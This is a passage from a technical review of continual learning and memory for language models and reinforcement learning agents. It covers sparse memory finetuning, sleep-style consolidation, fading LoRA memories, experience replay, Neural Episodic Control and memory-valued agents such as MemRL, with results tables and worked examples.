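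The methods also used different optimizers. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, which uses earlier gradients to adapt the step size for each weight. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, LoRA reached at most 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and LoRA's NaturalQuestions score still fell to 0.09.

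A second experiment used 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia pages associated with 100 questions, with 10,000 trainable slots per batch. Here full finetuning and LoRA learned as much as the sparse method but again forgot more.

The choice of slots mattered as well as their number. Training the 500 slots with the highest raw counts taught the model about as much but caused more forgetting, and the difference was larger with 50 slots. Using the TriviaQA facts themselves as the background also increased forgetting, because the scores then no longer protected slots that ordinary text uses.

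The method therefore protects whatever the background text represents. The background counts stay fixed during training, so nothing specifically protects the slots that store the first new fact from being overwritten when the model learns the thousandth. The model's score on the new facts kept improving over the 1,000 facts, which suggests that this lack of protection did little harm on a stream of that length. A model that learned for years would face a far longer stream, and might need to add its new knowledge to the background as it learned.

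Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval from a text store is the natural way to learn facts today. They are more interested in skills such as coding, where it is unclear what a system should retrieve, but they leave tests of such skills to later work. Their evidence so far comes from learning facts, where external memory is already strong.

### Adding memory layers to a finished model

Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, but most developers start with a pretrained model that has none. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three feed-forward layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model, with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they first had to train the new layers on general instructions to restore its abilities.

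The same four researchers then kept the feed-forward layers and added the memory beside them (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*). They trained the model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions and tested forgetting with perplexity on Wikipedia text and with general quiz questions.

| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | Quiz accuracy |
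|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces feed-forward layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added beside them | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Adding memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as it did with LoRA or full finetuning. LoRA with smaller steps might also have learned less and forgotten less. The difference in forgetting would be easier to interpret if the methods had learned similar amounts, as they had in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

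The gain of 2.5 points is small, since sampling error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.5 points. The gain also depended on the rule for choosing memory slots. Both memory rows in the table use KL divergence to compare a slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in the background. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the same design scored 34.6%, hardly better than no training. Letting the model also learn how strongly to weight the memory raised that score to 36.9%.

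Each memory layer in the follow-up had only 16,384 slots, compared with a million in the original experiment, and had received little training before the medical questions. The results therefore support the claim that sparse updates cause little forgetting, but they don't show that a memory added late can learn as much as one present from the start.

### Long streams of facts in ordinary weights

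Two other studies show how hard it is to keep many facts in a model's weights without a memory layer. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before training the next.

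At the end of training, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when training had repeated each fact in the same words, but 46% when training had used 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

The varied examples helped mainly by making later updates less harmful. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing varied examples or repetition separately for each stage. The model retained 44 to 48% on the first fact when the later ones used varied examples, and 8 to 9% when they used repetition. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition also changed the weights more, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of these larger changes from the effect of variety.

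Some of the lost facts left traces. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, but the statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the increase that training had produced in its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it). About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a fact learned later. This resembles functional forgetting, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the answers could be recovered.

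They also tried to separate the updates with a penalty that made successive adapters respond to different directions in the input. Overlap between adapters fell by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, too little to count as a clear gain. Separating the updates may not help much while every adapter still acts on every input. A memory slot affects only the tokens that select it, which may be why sparse updates did better in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

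The updates also did more general damage. After the updates on the twenty facts with varied examples, the model's average score on a small test of mathematics, knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy at using an unrelated invented fact supplied in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. Writing to the weights can therefore also make a model worse at using an external memory.

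Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, tested whether the classical remedies work better together. Their models learned 100 tasks in sequence, totaling 5,000 to 10,000 question-answer pairs. After the last task, models trained with plain finetuning could answer an average of 1.2% of all the questions. The best single remedy raised this to 8.1%, and the best combination raised it to 34.9%.

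That combination used replay of self-generated examples, distillation from the model's previous version, and a penalty on changes to important weights. After each task, the team also merged the LoRA weights into the model and started a fresh set. Replay and merging helped most, and each made the other more effective. On real quiz questions, the gains from using each alone added up to 13.9 points, while using both together gained 46.9 points.

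Even the best combinations only slowed forgetting. Accuracy on a task halved after one or two further tasks with plain finetuning, and after 19 to 44 with the strongest combination for each dataset. Every method also weakened the model's general abilities in mathematics and knowledge. Since the test repeated the training questions word for word, a lookup table could have answered nearly all of them.

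### Memories that train themselves during use

In all these experiments, learning happens in separate training runs. Titans (2024), a design from Google researchers, instead trains part of the model while it reads. *Tell Me What To Learn* describes Titans as updating the weights of a memory module according to how surprising new information is. Information is surprising if the module predicts it badly, which makes the gradient large. But surprise is an imperfect guide to what will matter later. A random serial number is harder to predict than a small change to a customer's address, though the new address may be far more useful.

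A small network can also run into the same trouble as the two-weight example, since new updates change weights that hold older information. Nested Learning, a later proposal from Google, deals with this by letting different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe how it works in an architecture called Hope. An ordinary transformer has only the two extremes, attention that changes at every token and feed-forward layers that never change after training. Hope fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks, and each block updates after a fixed number of tokens:

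$$C_\ell=\frac{C_{\max}}{f_\ell}$$

Here $C_\ell$ is the number of tokens between updates of block $\ell$, $C_{\max}$ is the interval for the slowest block, and $f_\ell$ is the number of times block $\ell$ updates for each update of the slowest block.

If three blocks update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens, the fastest changes 256 times for each change in the slowest. Each block adds up its corrections over its interval and applies them in one step. If the fastest block loses something it has just learned, a slower block may still hold it.

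Behrouz and colleagues say that this postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it. The blocks have a fixed capacity, and the model can still forget when they all update at once. In the example, all the blocks update together every 4,096 tokens, because each update interval is a multiple of the one before. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that the model needs to move knowledge out of each block into something more stable before the block changes.

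### Consolidation during sleep

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents a way to train the memory without causing forgetting. The model alternates between an active phase, when it takes in new data, and a sleep phase, when it receives little or no input and reorganizes what it has learned. This is meant to consolidate new memories so that they last. Behrouz and colleagues compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

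In the first stage of sleep, the model activates unused parameters in a slower block. The model from before this expansion acts as the teacher, and the expanded model as the student. The teacher generates text and hides part of it. The student tries to continue the text, and reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to what the teacher wrote. The student also generates text and learns to match the teacher's predictions on it. The new knowledge goes mainly into the newly activated parameters, so the old ones can stay stable. The model then switches off some parameters in the faster block to make room for new learning.

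In the second stage, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice data, focusing on what it has recently learned, and trains on it without human supervision. It also randomly combines parts of the network that aren't normally used together, to connect different kinds of knowledge.

Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped in tests of learning facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning, and that adding parameters was important. Google Research claims only that sleep mitigates catastrophic forgetting. The framework combines two classical remedies, expansion and replay of self-generated data, and has the drawbacks of both. The slower blocks need new parameters for each round of sleep, and a teacher that has learned something false can pass the error to its student.

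### Deciding what to keep and what to let fade

Documents can contain information that a memory should not keep, so *Tell Me What To Learn* lets a user state in plain language what to learn from each one. For example, a clinic could have the system use old phone calls to learn when a nurse should involve a doctor, but ignore the outdated doses mentioned in them. The system adds the user's instruction to the text that a MemoryLLM-style memory compresses into vectors. Its weights stay fixed during use.

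On a test with deliberately false facts, the trained model scored 84.1 out of 100 for learning the right facts without disturbing others, while the original MemoryLLM scored 38.7. Most of the gain came from ignoring facts when told to, which the trained model did 77% of the time and the original did 19% of the time. The trained model stayed well ahead of the alternatives over more than 400 documents. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the researchers trained the model only to read its memory, not to write to it. A system that kept written notes under the same instructions scored 74.5 without any special training, so part of the trained model's remaining lead may come from training on similar examples.

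Other information is worth storing but only for a time, such as what a user had for breakfast. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, built a memory in LoRA weights that fades at a different rate for different facts. The adapter has 32 columns of weights, and each fact uses two of them, which gives 496 possible pairs. After $\Delta t$ days, the system shrinks each column $B_i$:

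$$B_i\;\leftarrow\;B_i\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_i}$$

After 50 days, a column keeps about 14% of its strength if its lifespan $\tau_i$ is 25 days, and 97% if its lifespan is 1,600 days. A small controller network decides whether to store each new fact, how many training steps to spend on it and what lifespan to give it. A second, fixed adapter has learned to answer "Unknown" when the trace of a fact is weak.

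Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested this on simulated user histories lasting two to four years. The model had to recall facts while they were valid and decline to answer once they had expired. Averaged over five kinds of facts, it scored 0.56 out of 1. The best standard continual-learning method scored 0.42. It recalled 82% of the valid facts but never recognized that a fact had expired.

When the researchers trained the text store's manager, retrieval from the store scored 0.55, about the same as the fading weights. The fading memory was also poor at keeping permanent facts, scoring 0.40 against 0.65 for a version that wrote everything strongly. Each pair of columns shares a column with 60 of the other 495 pairs, and every write resets the lifespan of the columns it uses. A lasting fact, such as a user's profession, could therefore fade at the rate meant for a short-lived one, such as what they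 ate for breakfast. Giving long-lived facts their own columns raised their recall from 34% to 75%, but the model then recognized expired long-lived facts only 27% of the time, down from 78%.

Retrieval improved much more when the researchers provided information about how long each fact would stay valid. Its score rose to 0.64 with a model of the same size and to 0.82 with a 122-billion-parameter model. In this test, providing this information helped more than moving the facts into the weights.

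## How has reinforcement learning used external memory for lifelong learning?

In most of the continual-learning experiments described so far, language models learned facts or labels. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn how to act, and it forgets easily because its training data depend on its own behaviour. If a robot learns the way to its charger and then practises opening doors, it collects no data about the charger while it practises, and the new training can overwrite the weights it used to get there. An agent can also forget within a single task, because a better policy takes it to new situations and it stops seeing the ones it started with. Tasks and rewards may also change without warning, and the agent has to learn from its experience in whatever order it comes.

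*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts from a set of base policies, such as every policy that a given neural network could follow with different weights. Learning means switching between base policies in response to experience. An agent has stopped learning once it follows one of them forever, and a problem is continual if every optimal agent keeps switching. Ordinary Go isn't continual in this sense, because an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning.

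One example uses ten small grid worlds that share the same squares but differ in their walls and rewards. The world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing at every step, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. An agent that kept learning at a constant rate collected more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero.

Abel and colleagues treat an agent as any rule that turns a history of observations and actions into a choice of action, so under this definition a frozen network can count as a continual learner if its growing memory keeps changing what it does. The definition also doesn't require the agent to remember old tasks. The agent with the constant learning rate has to relearn each world whenever that world returns. An agent that kept what it had learned about all ten worlds, and could recognize which one it was in, should do better.

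Researchers have given agents memory for three purposes: to replay old experience while training the weights, to remember what the agent can no longer see during a task, and to look up past experience when choosing an action.

### Replaying experience to train the weights

Developers often avoid forgetting by simulating all of an agent's tasks at once, but a robot in the real world may have to learn one task at a time. For such cases, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEAR, a method that usually trains the agent on equal amounts of new experience and old experience stored in a buffer.

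Replay is harder in reinforcement learning than with labelled examples because the stored experience came from an older policy. CLEAR corrects for this by weighting each replayed action by the current policy's probability of choosing it, divided by the old policy's probability. If the old policy chose an action 50% of the time and the current one chooses it 5% of the time, the weight is 0.1. CLEAR caps the weights so that none grows too large. It also stores the old policy's action probabilities and estimates of future reward, and penalizes the network for drifting from them on replayed experience.

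The agents trained on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment, one at a time in a repeating cycle. The scores below are rewards averaged over all of training.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
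| Tasks in turn, with CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the drift penalty | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

One network could learn all three tasks at once, so the low scores from learning them in turn were due to forgetting rather than conflict between the tasks. CLEAR beat the separate networks on the exploration task and recovered about 80% of the loss on the other two. Training only on replayed experience also prevented forgetting, but it slowed the learning of new tasks because each one made up a smaller share of the buffer as it filled.

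Kirkpatrick and colleagues had worried that replay would need more storage as the number of tasks grew. CLEAR worked almost as well when its buffer held only 5 million of 900 million frames, kept as a random sample of all the frames so far. This is encouraging, but the test used only three tasks, which kept recurring. With 1,000 tasks, the same buffer would hold only about 5,000 frames of each. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did much better than elastic weight consolidation, although it received no signal when the game changed.

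Replay can't resolve a contradiction between tasks. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) points out that CLEAR's buffer may hold the same state and action with different rewards. If a robot earns a reward for picking up a cup in one task and a penalty for it in another, and the two scenes look identical, more replay won't help the network predict which it will get.

CLEAR's agent doesn't read from the buffer while acting, so new experience can affect its behaviour only after gradient steps have changed the weights. Other agents read from a memory as they act, but only to keep track of the current episode (one run of a task from start to finish), for example to recall where they saw a key before turning a corner. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of working memory, because it usually starts empty in each episode. Lifelong learning requires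 a memory that lasts from one episode to the next.

### A dictionary of Q-values

Pritzel and colleagues' own agent, Neural Episodic Control, keeps a lasting memory of how well each action turned out. It stores this as Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues with its policy:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s,a\Big]$$

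Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with its weights, needed more than 200 hours of play to match the scores that people reach on Atari games in two hours. Pritzel and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training steps needed to keep a network from overwriting what it has learned. Information about a reward also travels back slowly, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it.

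Neural Episodic Control keeps the Q-values in a table instead. An encoder network turns the screen into a key $h$. For each possible action there is a dictionary of up to 500,000 entries, each with the key of an earlier state and a Q-value. To estimate the value of an action, the agent finds the 50 nearest keys in that action's dictionary and averages their Q-values, giving closer keys more weight:

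$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i Q_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},\qquad k_i=\frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2+0.001}$$

Suppose the dictionary for "left" returns just two entries, at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4, with Q-values of 8 and 3. Their weights are about 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate for "left" is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0. If the estimate for "right" is 5.5, the agent goes left. (During training it occasionally picks a random action instead, to explore.)

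The agent then works out a new estimate from what happened. It adds up the discounted rewards of the next $N$ steps, plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it reaches. Pritzel and colleagues used 100 steps and a discount of 0.99, but two steps and a discount of 0.9 are easier to follow. If the rewards are 1 and 2, and the best action in the state after that has a Q-value of 10, the new estimate is

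$$Q_{\text{new}}=1+0.9\times 2+0.9^2\times 10=10.9$$

Since the current key isn't in the dictionary yet, the agent adds it with the value 10.9. The next time it encounters exactly the same key, the distance to that entry is zero, so the entry gets almost all the weight. A single experience has then raised the estimate for "left" from 7.0 to about 10.85 without any training of the network.

If the key is already in the dictionary, the agent updates its value:

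$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{new}}-Q)$$

Suppose the second attempt goes worse and gives an estimate of 6.9. With $\alpha=0.5$, the stored value moves halfway, from 10.9 to 8.9. A step this large is safe because it changes only one entry.

### Fast at first, slower later

Pritzel and colleagues tested their agent on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. Model-free episodic control is an earlier table-based agent from some of the same researchers, and prioritised replay is a DQN that replays its more informative experiences more often.

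| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Model-free episodic control | DQN | Prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

The dictionary gave Neural Episodic Control a large early lead, but prioritised replay overtook it by 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play. Reward clipping also explains some of the lead on individual games. The DQN agents trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so they couldn't tell a large reward from a small one. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they mostly collected small rewards, while Neural Episodic Control also went after enemies worth many more points.

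Gradient descent still trains the encoder, so keys stored earlier go stale, as they do in a Memorizing Transformer during training. If the same screen later produces a different key, the agent adds a second entry and leaves the first uncorrected. Training also adjusts the stored keys that the agent retrieves, and Pritzel and colleagues rely on the encoder changing slowly enough for the other keys to stay useful.

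Their comparison with model-free episodic control shows why they accepted this. In their tests, that agent computed its keys with a fixed random projection of the pixels, so the keys never went stale. But a random projection can't learn which pixels matter, and in many games the best action depends on a few of them. The agent with the trained encoder had a higher median score at every stage.

*Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) criticizes both table-based agents for generalizing poorly, and describes episodic control as a method for nearly deterministic environments, where repeating an action reliably gives the same result. When results depend heavily on chance, one good outcome can make a bad action look attractive until more visits correct the entry.

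### Learning how to use past experience

Neural Episodic Control uses a fixed formula to average what it retrieves. In 2022, two teams with members at DeepMind instead trained networks to interpret the retrieved experience.

In *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) added a second network that searches past experience for the agent. It searches trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. For each moment in a trajectory, the key summarizes what had happened up to then, and the value summarizes what happened afterwards. An agent in a similar situation can therefore retrieve what happened last time. The system recomputes these summaries with the current encoder so that they don't become stale. To limit computation, it searches only a random sample of the stored trajectories, 256 in the Atari tests.

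On Atari games, retrieval raised the mean score of R2D2, a strong agent with a recurrent network, by about 11% over 2 billion steps, so the improvement lasted far beyond the point where Neural Episodic Control had lost its lead. The improvement disappeared when the agent's own state formed the query, a version the researchers compare to episodic control, but they tested this only on the ten games where retrieval had helped most.

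The team also trained agents on fixed collections of recorded experience. In a simulation where agents moved objects on a grid, retrieval made no difference with 10 tasks but clearly helped with 20 and 30, perhaps because a network of fixed size has less room for each task when there are more of them. In BabyAI, a set of 40 navigation levels with written instructions, success rose from 45% to 64% when the agent could search experience of the current level, and to 74% when it could search all levels. On levels that combined several simpler ones, 54% of what the agent retrieved came from other levels, compared with 21% on the rest, so a shared memory can help an agent build a solution from parts of old ones.

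In *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) gave a Go program access to about 50 million positions from expert games on a 9×9 board. A frozen encoder finds positions similar to the current one, and the program receives each with its next ten moves, the final board and the result. A trained network processes this information, and a search through possible continuations then picks the move.

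The most relevant test for continual learning was against Pachi, a strong Go program whose style led to positions unlike those in memory. The team recorded games against Pachi and added about 600,000 positions, which enlarged the memory by little more than 1%. The agent's win rate against Pachi rose without further training. This is a clear case of a frozen agent improving through new memory entries, although the team didn't test whether the additions changed its play against other opponents.

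The benefit depended on a large memory and on the search through continuations. With only 1% of the original positions in memory, the program predicted worse than the same network trained without retrieval. Retrieval also helped much less when the program chose moves without looking ahead. When the team gave it random positions instead of similar ones, the version that looked ahead still played somewhat better than the one trained without retrieval, so part of the benefit came from what the weights had learned during training.

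### Learning a new task from an empty memory

Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, tested whether an agent could learn a task it had never seen by filling a memory while its weights stayed fixed. They started from the Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the recent past and the total reward still to come. When the agent acts, the software sets that total to a high value, and the model predicts actions that would usually go with it.

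Earlier methods for learning tasks in context put whole episodes in the prompt, which becomes expensive when episodes last thousands of steps. The Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer uses a short context and searches a memory for relevant pieces of earlier episodes. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. The memory starts empty.
2. At each step, an embedding model turns the recent states, actions and rewards into a query, and the system finds the most similar pieces in memory.
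3. It ranks these pieces again by adding a score for the total reward of the episode each came from.
4. The transformer attends to the best pieces and predicts the next action.
5. When the episode ends, the system adds it to the memory.

The ranking in step 3 favours experience that is both similar and successful. For example, one piece of experience might have a similarity score of 0.9 and come from an episode with a reward score of 0.1, while another has a similarity score of 0.7 and an episode reward score of 0.8. If both scores count equally, the totals are 1.0 and 1.5, so the less similar piece ranks higher.

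In Dark-Room, one of the test environments, the agent sees only its own coordinates and has to find an invisible goal. The retrieval agent trained on 80 goal positions and then had 40 episodes to find each of 20 new ones. On a 10×10 grid, it came close to the best possible score and outperformed an ordinary Decision Transformer and two established methods for in-context reinforcement learning, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Those models had two full episodes in context, between 200 and 2,000 steps, while the retrieval agent had 50 steps. It also outperformed them on larger grids. Its score there was no longer close to optimal, because a bigger room takes more systematic exploration and the memory can't help until the agent has found the goal once.

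In Maze-Runner, where agents explore a 15×15 maze, only the retrieval agent improved over 30 episodes. It averaged a reward of about 0.4 in new mazes and 0.65 in the mazes it had trained on. A version that computed its keys with BERT, which was trained only on text, did about as well as one whose encoder was trained on the same kind of task.

The method didn't carry over to more complex tasks. Schmied and colleagues tested it on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and DMControl, and on the Procgen video games. On tasks held out from training, the retrieval agent had higher average scores than the other methods, but none of them improved from one episode to the next. Retrieval was therefore useful in some way, perhaps during training, but the results don't show that the agent learned the new tasks from its memory.

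Schmied and colleagues suggest several reasons. Their agents had trained on fairly few tasks, so the new tasks may have been too unfamiliar. A model that learns only to predict recorded actions also cannot judge whether an action was good, and may copy bad ones from its memory. Dark-Room doesn't show how much the agent learns, because an agent can solve it by copying a path that reached the goal.

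### From copying experience to revising it

Language models show a similar tendency to copy. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) compares models that see only a task with models that also see earlier attempts at it, but not the rewards those attempts received. Seeing the attempts raised the share of outputs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. The share that matched the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, while the share that matched the best rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%. Putting a bad attempt in the prompt can therefore make a model repeat it, though this experiment doesn't show whether models would still do so if they saw the rewards.

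*MemHarness* (2026) tries to prevent this by training a language model with reinforcement learning to criticize and rewrite what it retrieves before it acts. The paper reports that its 7-billion-parameter model outperformed larger commercial models in simulated household tasks and online shopping, with the biggest advantage in unfamiliar situations. Training also improved the model's performance with its memory switched off, so it had improved the weights as well as the use of the memory.

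*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) separates these two effects by studying retrieval both during fine-tuning and when the agent acts. Its memory is a fixed bank of complete trajectories, so the agent can't add new ones as it works. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) uses memory for the same purpose as CLEAR's buffer. It keeps successful and failed answers in two memories and uses them to guide the training of small language models, dropping the oldest entries when a memory is full. MemRL applies the idea of Neural Episodic Control to a frozen language model by learning Q-values for its memories.

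### Keeping old tasks in the same memory

Of the agents tested on these games and simulations, only CLEAR learned tasks in sequence while its developers kept measuring its performance on the old ones. CLEAR uses its memory to train the weights, while the other agents look up experience when they act, and those agents were tested under easier conditions. Pritzel and colleagues tested each Atari game separately. Goyal, Friesen and colleagues trained their agents on all the recorded tasks together, and Humphreys and colleagues added games against only one opponent. Schmied and colleagues emptied the memory before every new task. These experiments are good evidence that a memory can help an agent adapt quickly, but they don't measure whether the agent would still perform well on its first task after learning fifty others.

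When a dictionary in Neural Episodic Control is full, a new entry overwrites the one that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours in a lookup. During a long series of new tasks, the entries for an old task would therefore be overwritten first.

The agent could also lose an old task long before its memory filled up. Suppose two tasks produce the same key, and an action is worth 10 in task A and −10 in task B. After training on A, the dictionary holds the value 10. With $\alpha=0.5$, three visits during task B change it to 0, then −5, then −7.5. When task A returns, the agent avoids the action it should take. Task B has overwritten the value learned in task A, just as it could overwrite shared weights, and freezing the encoder wouldn't help. The key has to include something that distinguishes the tasks, such as the instruction or the rewards so far.

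Storing whole trajectories keeps the two experiences separate, but the search must still select the right one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to changing conditions without changing their weights, warns that searching by superficial similarity may return experience from a time when different rewards applied. Preferring recent entries helps after a permanent change but fails when an old situation returns, as it does in Abel and colleagues' ten grid worlds.

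The survey recommends checking how much of the retrieved experience is still valid, how well the agent performs without retrieval, and how it handles deliberately planted outdated memories. Researchers could run the same checks each time an old task returns.

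## Can an agent built on a frozen language model improve from its own experience?

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act in steps, for example by running code or searching the web, and adds the results to its prompt. Without a lasting memory, the agent starts every task with the same weights and no record of earlier tasks. Developers who want it to learn from experience usually give it an external memory, mostly of text. Ding and colleagues note that these agents adapt mainly through written reflections, buffers of past attempts and libraries of skills rather than through gradient steps.

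### Learning from one attempt to the next

Most of these systems follow the same loop. Take an agent that answers questions about a company's sales database:

1. The agent acts. Asked for last month's revenue, it adds up the prices in a table.
2. It receives feedback, such as a test result, a score or a correction. Here the user replies that the total is a hundred times too high.
3. It writes to its memory. It can save the whole attempt, a summary, or a lesson such as "this table lists prices in cents".
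4. On a later task, a search finds the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt.
5. The agent revises or deletes entries that have turned out to be wrong, outdated or useless. If the company switches the table to dollars, the lesson about cents has to go.

An early agent of this kind, *CLIN* (2023), worked in ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant. After repeated trials at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also wrote reflections on its attempts. Its memory raised its first-try score by 13 points on new tasks and by 4 points in new environments. Further practice added 7 points on new tasks and 17 points in new environments, so most of the improvement in a new environment came from experience gained there.

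### MemRL: a value for each memory

A memory entry can resemble the current task without helping with it, so *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent learn which memories tend to lead to success. Each entry contains a vector representing the task, a record of what the agent did, and a Q-value, which here estimates the reward the agent can expect from using the entry on a similar task.

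The search first collects the entries with the most similar tasks and discards any below a minimum similarity. It then ranks the rest by

$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,\hat s+\lambda\,\hat Q$$

where $\hat s$ and $\hat Q$ are the similarity and the Q-value after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts them on the same scale. Suppose three entries have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and Q-values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\lambda=0.5$, their scores are 0, 0.61 and −0.61. The second entry ranks first, even though the first one is more similar to the task.

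When the agent finishes the task, it receives a reward and moves the value of each entry it used part of the way towards that reward, using the same kind of update as Neural Episodic Control. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the value moves 30% of the way each time. If the agent uses the second entry and succeeds, the entry's value rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86. If the next attempt uses the same entry and fails, the value drops to 0.86 − 0.3 × 0.86, or about 0.60. The failure changes the value more than the success did because the value, which estimates the reward, was closer to 1 than to 0. The language model also summarizes each attempt, and the system stores the summary as a new entry with a starting value.

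Zhang and colleagues tested this on programming problems, operating-system and database tasks, a simulated household, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents went through each set of tasks ten times. In a separate test, the team froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks of every kind except the exam questions. The table shows averages across the tasks. MemP, the strongest competing method, stores procedures but chooses among them by fixed rules.

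| Method | Success on the tenth pass | Solved at least once in ten passes | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.1% | 74.3% | 70.9% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 67.9% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| Mem0 | 68.1% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| MemP | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| MemRL | 77.2% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

On new tasks, simple retrieval accounts for about two thirds of the gain over having no memory, and the learned values add about 3 points. The gains are larger on repeated tasks, where the memory may contain an earlier attempt at the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, MemRL scored 57.0% on the tenth pass, while the model without memory scored 35.7%. But a version that could learn only from its own attempts at the same question solved 61.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 60.6% for full MemRL. So the agent gained from retrying exam questions with feedback, but apparently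 learned nothing from one question that helped with another. On operating-system tasks, experience with one task did help with others, as MemRL solved 80.4% at least once and the restricted version solved 71.4%.

The team also claims that MemRL forgets less than MemP. On the exam, previously solved tasks made up an average of 4.1% of failures for MemRL and 5.1% for MemP. The averages in the table don't show the same advantage, since with either system the agent failed on the tenth pass at about 3% of the tasks it had solved at some point.

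Zhang and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge to the correct values on average, and they conclude that this prevents catastrophic forgetting. But the proof assumes a fixed mix of tasks, and in continual learning the mix can change. If a different but similar-looking kind of task dominates for a while, it can lower the value of a good entry, as can happen in Neural Episodic Control when two tasks share a key. The agent may then functionally forget the entry, passing over it when the first kind of task returns.

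### Memento: a value for each case in each situation

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by letting the value of a memory depend on the situation. Its agent keeps a bank of cases, each recording a state, the action the agent took and the reward it received. One language model, GPT-4.1, uses a retrieved case to plan the work, and another carries out the plan using tools. The agent adds every new case to the bank, including failures.

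To estimate how useful case $c$ would be in state $s$, the system averages the values from earlier occasions when the planner used that case, weighted by similarity as in Neural Episodic Control. It then chooses at random among the cases, favouring those with higher values:

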